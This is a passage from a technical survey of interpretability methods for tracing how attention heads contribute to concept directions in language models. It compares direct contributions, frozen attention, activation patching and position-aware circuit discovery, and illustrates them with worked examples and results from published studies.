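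The softmax is nonlinear, which makes this search difficult. The 2025 method replaced the softmax with relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of the other positions. Relative attention is linear, so it can be divided among components, but the method can credit components that had almost no effect.

Suppose three sources have scores of 5, 4 and 0. The top source gets 72.7 percent of the attention, and its relative attention is 5 − 2 = 3. If a component lowers the third score from 0 to −9, the top source's relative attention rises to 7.5, but its share of the attention rises only to 73.1 percent, because the third source was already getting almost none.

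*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this with a method called ACC++. It treats each pairing of an earlier component with a direction as a separate candidate signal and estimates how much each affects the actual attention weight. It then removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the components that supplied the signals gives a circuit for the prompt.

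The new circuits have far fewer connections. On indirect-object prompts, the average fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Removing the selected signals still brings the attention weight below the threshold, so the others weren't needed by that standard.

It is less certain whether people can understand the signals. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from examples where it was strong, then had a separate judge use the description to pick out such examples. The judge did better than chance for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. This is a low bar because even a vague description can beat chance.

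Direct contributions measure how much each source position adds to the concept score, while these methods help explain why the head attended to that position. If a source's signal lies mostly along v, the concept helped attract the attention. If the signal lies along another direction, the head may have attended for an unrelated reason, such as grammar, and picked up the concept along with everything else at that position.

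### Concept vectors injected at earlier positions

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, separated changes in attention from changes in values while keeping the text fixed. Each prompt listed ten labeled words. The researchers either added a concept vector to the residual stream at one word or did nothing, and asked the model to name the affected position or answer "none". They tested Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

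They found 32 "gate heads" in each model's middle layers that influenced whether it reported a position at all. They split the change in these heads' outputs into a value term and an attention term, with the interaction included in the value term. They then subtracted one term or the other and let the rest of the model run. In a separate test, they removed the part of the change in attention scores that came from altered keys or from altered queries. The table gives the percentage of injections that each model located correctly:

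| Removed from the gate heads | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3 | 69.3 | 83.7 |
| Attention term | 38.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Value term, with the interaction | 4.4 | 54.3 | 13.9 |
| Both terms | 1.4 | 49.8 | 2.6 |
| Score changes from altered queries | 43.6 | 67.3 | 83.1 |
| Score changes from altered keys | 32.1 | 65.4 | 58.2 |

Removing the value term did far more damage than removing the attention term in every model, but attention still seems to have mattered. Altered keys caused only part of the change in attention, yet removing that part did more damage than removing the whole attention term (last row).

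The likely reason is that the altered values and the altered attention weights interact. Subtracting the attention term leaves the altered values multiplied by the altered weights, whereas correcting the scores also changes the weights on those values. Some of the value term's effect therefore probably depended on the extra attention. The injected concept had changed the keys of earlier tokens, which increased the attention on the altered values.

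Attention mattered more directly in a later layer, where one or two "router heads" in each model helped determine which position it named. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the affected word. Zou and colleagues injected a vector at one word but forced the router heads to attend only to the token after another word, without changing any values directly. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, the answers were:

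| Position the model named | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one given the attention | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| The one with the injection | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |

(The remaining answers were other positions or "none".)

Tracing a router head's output with frozen attention would show which token supplied the answer, but it would not explain the main thing the model had to get right, which was attending to that token rather than to nine similar ones.

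The injected vectors were three to six times as long as the vectors they were added to, and the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. The effects may therefore differ in size for concepts that come from the text itself.

### Words split into pieces

In some computations, attention barely changes and the values account for nearly all of the effect. The clearest example comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, which tested Llama 2-7B on 6,409 pairs of split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model reconstructed "poor" well from its pieces but not "error".

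The researchers copied the attention output of layer 1 at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one, which closed 53 percent of the gap between the two words' final representations. The value vectors at the first piece accounted for nearly all of this effect. Copying the queries, keys or attention weights did almost nothing.

The interaction must also have been small, because copying only the values, while leaving the attention weights as they were in the failed run, reproduced nearly the whole effect. In the two-source example, the same swap would have reproduced only 0.25 of the 1.15.

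A second set of 6,254 pairs shared the first piece instead, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The layer's attention outputs were nearly the same within each pair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and copying them closed only 1 percent of the gap. So the information the heads moved depended almost entirely on the first piece, even though the different last pieces could have produced different queries and changed where the heads attended.

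Frozen attention is a good approximation here, but the setting was favorable because each input consisted of only a start marker and two pieces, so the heads had few positions to attend to. In ordinary text, a head may have hundreds.

### Heads that read and write the same concept

A head can also use one concept to decide both where to attend and what to write. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* models this mathematically with three assumptions:

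1. On the query-key side, the head's combined matrix is γvvᵀ plus a remainder. The positive number γ sets how strongly the concept attracts attention.
2. On the output-value side, the combined matrix is λvvᵀ plus a remainder. The positive number λ sets how strongly the head writes the concept.
3. Other heads, the MLP and the rest of the layer add only a limited amount of noise to the concept scores.

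If we ignore the remainders and the noise, a position with concept score s_i gives each source j an attention weight proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j). Its score then becomes

new s_i = s_i + λ Σ_j a_ij s_j

where a_ij is the weight on source j. A source's concept score appears twice, once in the weight and once in what the head writes.

Frozen attention holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses the effect of a source's concept score on its own weight. Suppose one source has a concept score of 2, ten others have a score of 0, γ s_i and λ are both 1, and the destination doesn't attend to itself. The first source gets 42 percent of the attention and contributes 0.85. If we halved its score, frozen attention would predict a contribution of 0.42. But its weight would also fall, to 21 percent, so it would contribute only 0.21.

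The paper proves that such a head increases existing differences in concept score between tokens. At first, the differences among the highest scores can grow fastest, so a few tokens stand out from the rest. After many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences shrink. In tests on images and text, a concept was usually easiest to detect from only the top 5 to 10 percent of scores on tokens that expressed it. A high score is therefore a better starting point for a trace than a moderate one, which may be mostly noise.

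The mathematical argument for this mechanism is stronger than the experimental evidence. Removing heads that read and write along a concept reduced the separation of high scores more than removing random heads did. However, the paper counts a head as aligned if both sides have any positive component along v, a much weaker condition than the model assumes. The equation also lets every token attend to every other, whereas in a decoder-only model two positions can usually attend to different sets of tokens. The equation is best treated as a simplified account of how a concept could attract attention to itself.

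### When frozen attention is enough

Frozen attention is enough to find what each head wrote along v in a particular run. It also works well for explaining the difference between two prompts if the heads attend to nearly the same places in both, as with the split words.

Attribution with frozen attention is less reliable for predicting what would happen if a source changed, and the size of the error can depend on the starting prompt. In the two-source example, "loved" contributes 1.20. If we start from the "loved" prompt, frozen attention seems adequate, since replacing only the transformed value of "loved" with that of "saw" would lower the score by 1.00, and replacing the attention weights as well would lower it by 1.15. But if we start from the "saw" prompt and insert only the transformed value of "loved", the score rises by just 0.25.

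Swapping the values between the two prompts, in both directions, helps check whether we can leave attention frozen. We usually can if each swap reproduces most of the difference between the prompts. If either swap falls well short, we also need to explain the attention scores in the heads responsible.

The check matters most when a model has to choose among similar sources, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the two opinions in the restaurant review. In these cases, the token that determines the choice may contribute nothing along the concept direction.

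## How the results compare with attribution to whole heads and layers

Many studies that look for the parts of a model behind a concept score whole attention heads, MLPs or layers. This is component-level attribution. A head's score is the sum of its source scores:

head's contribution = Σ_j a_j (f_j · v)

The example head's score is 0.474, the sum of its source scores. It would be the same if all of it came from "loved" or all of it from the comma, so we can't recover the source scores from the head score alone.

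A head's contributions from different positions can also cancel completely when summed. Suppose the head in the restaurant review example, with dot products of 2.0 at "great" and −2.0 at "awful", attends to both words equally. It then adds 1.0 from "great" and −1.0 from "awful", for a total of zero. The head would look unimportant in a ranking of whole heads, although removing only what it wrote from "awful" would raise the score by 1.0.

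### Scoring heads by zeroing them

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored whole heads for six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome and no emotion words. Each prompt began with an instruction to reply in one of the six emotions, such as anger or sadness. To get a direction for each emotion, they read the residual stream at the last token, subtracted the average over the six emotions for the same event, and averaged the differences over all events.

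To score a head, they set its output to zero and measured how much the emotion score changed immediately after the same attention block. They described this as a causal analysis that heads require, whereas for MLP neurons they simply projected each neuron's output onto the direction. For heads, however, the two procedures give the same number. If x is the residual stream entering the layer, the score after the attention block is

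s = x · v + Σ over heads of (head output · v)

The heads in a layer run in parallel, so zeroing one leaves the others unchanged. Llama also adds their outputs to the residual stream without normalizing them first. Zeroing a head therefore gives

change in s = −(head output · v) = −Σ_j a_j (f_j · v)

This equals the negative of the head's direct contribution, so one ordinary run of the model is enough to score every head. The equality doesn't hold in models that normalize the attention block's output, such as Gemma 3.

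Wang and colleagues also zeroed the top heads in every layer at once, on new prompts, and added up the emotion scores from all layers. Zeroing the first few heads per layer caused most of the drop, and zeroing random heads made almost no difference. Later layers could respond to the change, so this experiment does test downstream effects. But some of the drop was guaranteed, because these heads had the largest direct contributions. A vector that an early head writes also stays in the residual stream, so adding up the scores from all layers counts its loss many times.

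Their test of generated text is more convincing. They removed the emotion instruction and added typical activity for one emotion to selected heads and neurons. The replies then expressed the right emotion in 99.65 percent of cases, compared with 91.22 percent when they added the emotion's direction to the residual stream. So the selected heads and neurons can produce emotional text together, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

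Splitting the head scores by source position would help explain why the study found that circuits for different emotions overlapped more in their heads (0.454 on average) than in their neurons (0.056). Wang and colleagues interpret the shared heads as general pathways for emotional context. A simpler explanation is that these heads copy whichever emotion the instruction names. If so, most of their contributions should come from the word "anger" or "sadness", or from tokens just after it that already encode the emotion. Large contributions from the description of the event would suggest that the heads do more than copy.

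### Heads that read from two places

Chughtai and colleagues made this kind of split for factual recall. Their main experiments used Pythia-2.8B and 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Besides subject heads, they defined relation heads by the same tenfold ratio reversed, and called the rest mixed heads. They describe this boundary as somewhat arbitrary.

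All three types raise the logit of the correct answer, so a score for the whole head can't tell them apart. They do different things, however:

- Subject heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question. Some raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country.
- Relation heads raise many possible answers. On the sports prompts they raised a range of sports, with little regard for who the athlete was.
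- Mixed heads make two separate additions, one from the subject and one from the relation.

Among the ten heads with the largest contributions on each prompt, 37 percent were subject heads, 33 percent were relation heads and 30 percent were mixed. Mixed heads supplied 27 percent of the correct answer's logit, compared with 24 percent from relation heads, 18 percent from subject heads and 30 percent from MLPs. (These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit.)

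One mixed head in layer 22 shows how much a total can hide. The table gives its contributions to the logit of the correct sport:

| Athlete | Correct answer | From the name | From "plays the sport of" | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 1.127 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.456 |

The head's totals for Jordan and Brady are nearly equal, but 72 percent of Jordan's total came from the relation, compared with 39 percent of Brady's.

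The relation column also shows that a token's contribution can depend on information from earlier tokens. The words "plays the sport of" supported the right sport in all three prompts, even though the words were the same each time. For Brady, "football" was the token they raised most. Their positions must already have held information about the athlete, which earlier heads had moved there from the name.

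Chughtai and colleagues confirmed this in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head in that model read only from the relation but could still favor basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the name, the head favored the same set of sports for every player. The head's source scores were all assigned to the relation, although the choice of sport depended on the name.

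This problem is why they warn about longer prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, a prompt of about ten tokens was long enough to cause it.

### Circuits that separate positions

Many studies look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do a task by itself. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors this causes. A connection with a large positive score at one position and a large negative score at another can seem unimportant. A connection with small scores at many positions can outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

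Both errors changed which connections ranked highest on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Letting opposite signs cancel across positions, instead of adding absolute scores, changed 17.1 percent of the connections in the top 1 percent. Ranking by the total over positions instead of the largest single score changed 17.5 percent. Changing only the prompts changed less than 4 percent.

Their own method extends edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It works as follows:

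1. Run the model on a prompt and on a contrast prompt, and calculate the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to each head's output.
2. For each head, destination and source, replace only the source's value vector with the one from the contrast prompt. Recalculate the head's output at that destination.
3. Take the dot product of the change in output with the gradient. This estimates how much the measure would change.
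4. Do the same for the source's key vector and the destination's query vector.
5. Starting at the final position, build a circuit by repeatedly adding the strongest connection that leads into it.

The method is close to the projection used for direct contributions. Suppose the measure is the concept score immediately after the attention block. The gradient is then v, and replacing the value vector at source j gives

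estimated change = a_j (f_j* − f_j) · v

where f_j* is the transformed value from the contrast prompt. The value scores are thus differences in direct contributions with the attention weights held fixed. The key and query scores add what frozen attention leaves out, because step 4 recalculates the softmax inside the head.

Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits' faithfulness by replacing every connection outside them and checking whether the model still behaved the same way. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and a correct answer is a number above 41. The team used 500 prompts to find a circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Circuits that separated positions had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

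Part of this saving follows from the definition, because a circuit without positions must include each chosen connection at every position. But the small circuits could not have stayed faithful if those connections had been necessary at every position. Including positions also gives the method many more connections to choose from. On the indirect-object task, the graph for GPT-2 small has about 593,000 connections with positions and 32,491 without them. The graph for Llama-3-8B has about 26 million with positions.

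The pattern was similar for the indirect-object task in both models and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. The bias test used prompts that Llama answered wrongly because of a stereotype, such as taking "she" to mean the nurse when the sentence was about the doctor. Some small circuits often gave the correct answer, but the biased answer replaced it as the circuits grew. A partial circuit can evidently behave differently from the full model, so faithfulness at one size is weak evidence of faithfulness at another.

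### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Averaging position scores over many prompts requires positions that play the same role in each prompt. Haklay and colleagues define these positions with a schema, an ordered list of labeled spans that together cover the whole prompt. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the event span, even if they differ in token count. To score a pair of spans, they sum the scores between the spans' tokens in each prompt, then average over prompts.

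Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas and applied them. It did better when it also received a list of the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. For the greater-than task, its schema put the whole start year in one span without the list, but separated "17" from "41" with it, as the human-designed schema did. This split makes sense because only the last two digits determine which answers are correct. Small circuits were also more faithful with the list.

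Schemas could help with sentiment too. In a set of film reviews, we could average the contributions from the opinion, the punctuation after it and the rest of the text. But every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. The indirect-object prompts already needed two datasets, one for each order of the names, and ordinary reviews vary much more. Each span's score is also a sum of signed token scores, so positive and negative scores can again cancel within a span.

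### How much cancels across positions

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this cancellation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The team found circuits for tokens of different frequencies to test whether rare and common tokens used different circuits. Their discovery method made one decision about each connection for all positions, so they also estimated a separate score for each connection at each position.

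Adding the signed scores over positions kept 87 to 93 percent of the absolute total, and the rest canceled. Even a small overall loss like this can be concentrated in a few important connections, and the indirect-object results show that the top of a ranking can change considerably.

Cancellation also makes differences between circuits hard to interpret. Suppose a connection scores +5 at the last position and −4 at an earlier one for rare words, and +5 and 0 for common words. The totals are 1 and 5, which suggests that the model uses the connection five times as much for common words, even though the scores differ only at the earlier position. For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues could not divide the difference between frequency groups into a part due to which connections the model used and a part due to the positions where it used them.

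When two circuits shared a connection, its pattern over positions was almost the same for rare and common words. The average cosine similarity was 0.978 to 0.990 between frequency groups and 0.981 to 0.995 within them. This difference was statistically reliable but tiny. It is based on estimated scores, and the team did not test whether the position patterns affected the models' answers.

They also tested the connections common to all frequency groups in two ways, keeping either only those connections or every outgoing connection of the same components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A set of whole heads can therefore pass a test that the specific connections between them would fail.

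### Flow routes against patching circuits

Position-aware circuits depend on a contrast prompt, whereas the flow routes of Ferrando and Voita need only the original prompt. On the indirect-object task, the routes in GPT-2 small included general-purpose heads as well as those of the circuit found by patching. Some of the general-purpose heads had at least one connection in the routes on nearly every prompt.

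These heads largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for contrast prompts with three different names. The subtraction leaves only what is specific to a repeated name. The previous-token heads, which belong to the known circuit, also appeared about as often on the contrast prompts. UNPACK's layer-0 heads, which received credit regardless of the task, are probably general-purpose too.

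The greater-than task gave a more surprising result. The original patching study replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, and Ferrando and Voita started with the same contrast. The heads that mattered for the original prompts appeared in the routes just as often when the start year ended in 01. When it ended in 00, the heads known for the greater-than computation became less important.

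Ferrando and Voita argue that this makes sense because a model still has to find a larger number after 01, where "00" would be wrong, whereas after 00 it has almost nothing to rule out. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast that a person has to choose.

The experiment supports part of that conclusion by showing that a comparison can change with the contrast prompt, but its frequencies describe the routes, so they are only indirect evidence about patching. The two methods' results for 01 could also both be correct. The relevant heads favor numbers above 41 after "1741" and numbers above 01 after "1701". They may be equally active in both cases but produce different outputs. Patching detects the difference because it swaps in the heads' outputs from after 01, which favor answers that are too low for 1741. The routes record only whether a connection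 was strong enough to count, so they can miss this difference.

### Contribution or difference from a baseline

A contribution measures how much of the score a head supplied on one prompt. Patching measures how the result would change if the head had behaved as it did on another prompt. These can give opposite rankings. Suppose that two heads make the following contributions to positive sentiment:

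| Head | With "loved" | With "saw" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Head A supplied more of the score with "loved", but head B accounts for nearly all of the difference between the prompts. If we read the score immediately after patching in a head's output from the "saw" prompt, it would fall by 0.02 for A and 0.29 for B. Subtracting the head's contribution in one prompt from its contribution in the other gives the same result without patching. If we read the score at a later layer, the change from patching also includes the effects on the layers in between, which may be one reason LOCOS and patching agreed on so few of the top heads.

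One practical advantage of contributions is that they work on any prompt, including ordinary text for which nobody has designed a contrast. Another is that computing them doesn't require intervening on the model, so self-repair and unnatural activations can't distort them. Ferrando and Voita make a similar argument for flow routes.

Comparing two prompts can also hide the source of an answer. In the copying task, the answer appeared early in the sequence, before the part that the contrast prompt changed. The position scores there were exactly zero in all 75 runs, although the model had to get the answer from that part of the text. The zeros are correct because nothing differed there between the two prompts. A method that measured contributions on the original prompt could still have found a large contribution from the answer.

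Patching is useful because a large contribution may have no effect on what the model does. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also show why finding the right heads isn't enough. On subject-verb agreement, circuits found by edge attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the essential link between the input and the first MLP. A circuit for naming categories was 61 percent faithful when used to match capitals with countries. The circuit for matching capitals with countries was 20 percent faithful when used to name categories, although the overlap between the two circuits was the same in both directions.

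It is therefore encouraging that Ferrando and Voita's routes contain most of the known heads, but this doesn't show that the routes are sufficient. *Harmonic Circuit* cut the selected routes in two music models, and that test is better evidence that such routes can matter.

A patching circuit that passes a causal test is one set of connections that is enough for the task, but others may work too. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each frequency group. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three, yet the circuits performed equally well.

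A sensible first step in tracing a concept is to compute the direct contributions by source position, because they use v and show which positions each head read from. A contrast prompt can then remove what both texts share, and knockouts or patching can test the few connections that remain.

### Cost and the choice of method

Patching every connection in GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 runs, even without separating token positions. The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the number of runs for exhaustive patching grows with the number of connections, while gradient methods need a small, constant number.

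The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that the estimate was too low by a factor of 4.4 for one head in the indirect-object circuit, which ranked seventh by actual patching but 27th by the estimate. The method still recovered 95 percent of the 20 most important heads, so it works reasonably well for making a shortlist.

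Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging gradients at five points between the contrast and original inputs. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from a single gradient on all six tasks. But with the usual measure for the indirect-object task, both kinds of gradient-based circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

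The table compares the main methods. "Causal" means the method changes something inside the model and measures the effect. A pass through the model is either forward, to compute an output, or backward, to compute gradients.

| Method | Question it answers | Specific to a direction? | Signed? | Causal? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | Where did the head attend? | No | No | No | One forward pass |
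| Attention weight times vector length | How large a vector did the head move from each source? | No | No | No | One forward pass |
| Direct contribution by source | How much did the head add to the concept score from each source? | Yes | Yes | No, but exact where the head writes | One forward pass |
| Direct contribution of a whole head | How much did the head add from all sources together? | Yes | Yes | No, but exact where the head writes | One forward pass |
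| Attention knockout | What changes if a destination can't attend to a source? | Yes, if we measure the concept score | Yes | Yes | One forward pass per cut |
| Value zeroing | What changes if a source's content is missing but attention stays the same? | Yes, if we measure the concept score | Yes | Yes | One forward pass per cut |
| Attention rollout | How much attention links two tokens over several layers? | No | No | No | One forward pass |
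| Information Flow Routes | Which connections supplied most of each vector? | No | No | No | One forward pass |
| Tracing with frozen attention | Which earlier tokens and heads supplied the concept? | Yes | Yes | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| UNPACK | Which components built the vectors and attention scores behind a result? | Only at the first step | Yes | No | One forward pass, then passing credit back |
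| Query-key attribution | Why did the head attend to this source? | It can be | Yes | No | One forward pass, plus trained autoencoders to name the features |
| Activation patching | What changes if a component behaves as it did on another prompt? | Yes, if we measure the concept score | Yes | Yes | One forward pass per component or connection |
| Position-aware attribution patching | Roughly what would patching each connection do at each position? | Yes, if we measure the concept score | Yes | An estimate | Two forward passes and one backward pass, plus recalculated head outputs |
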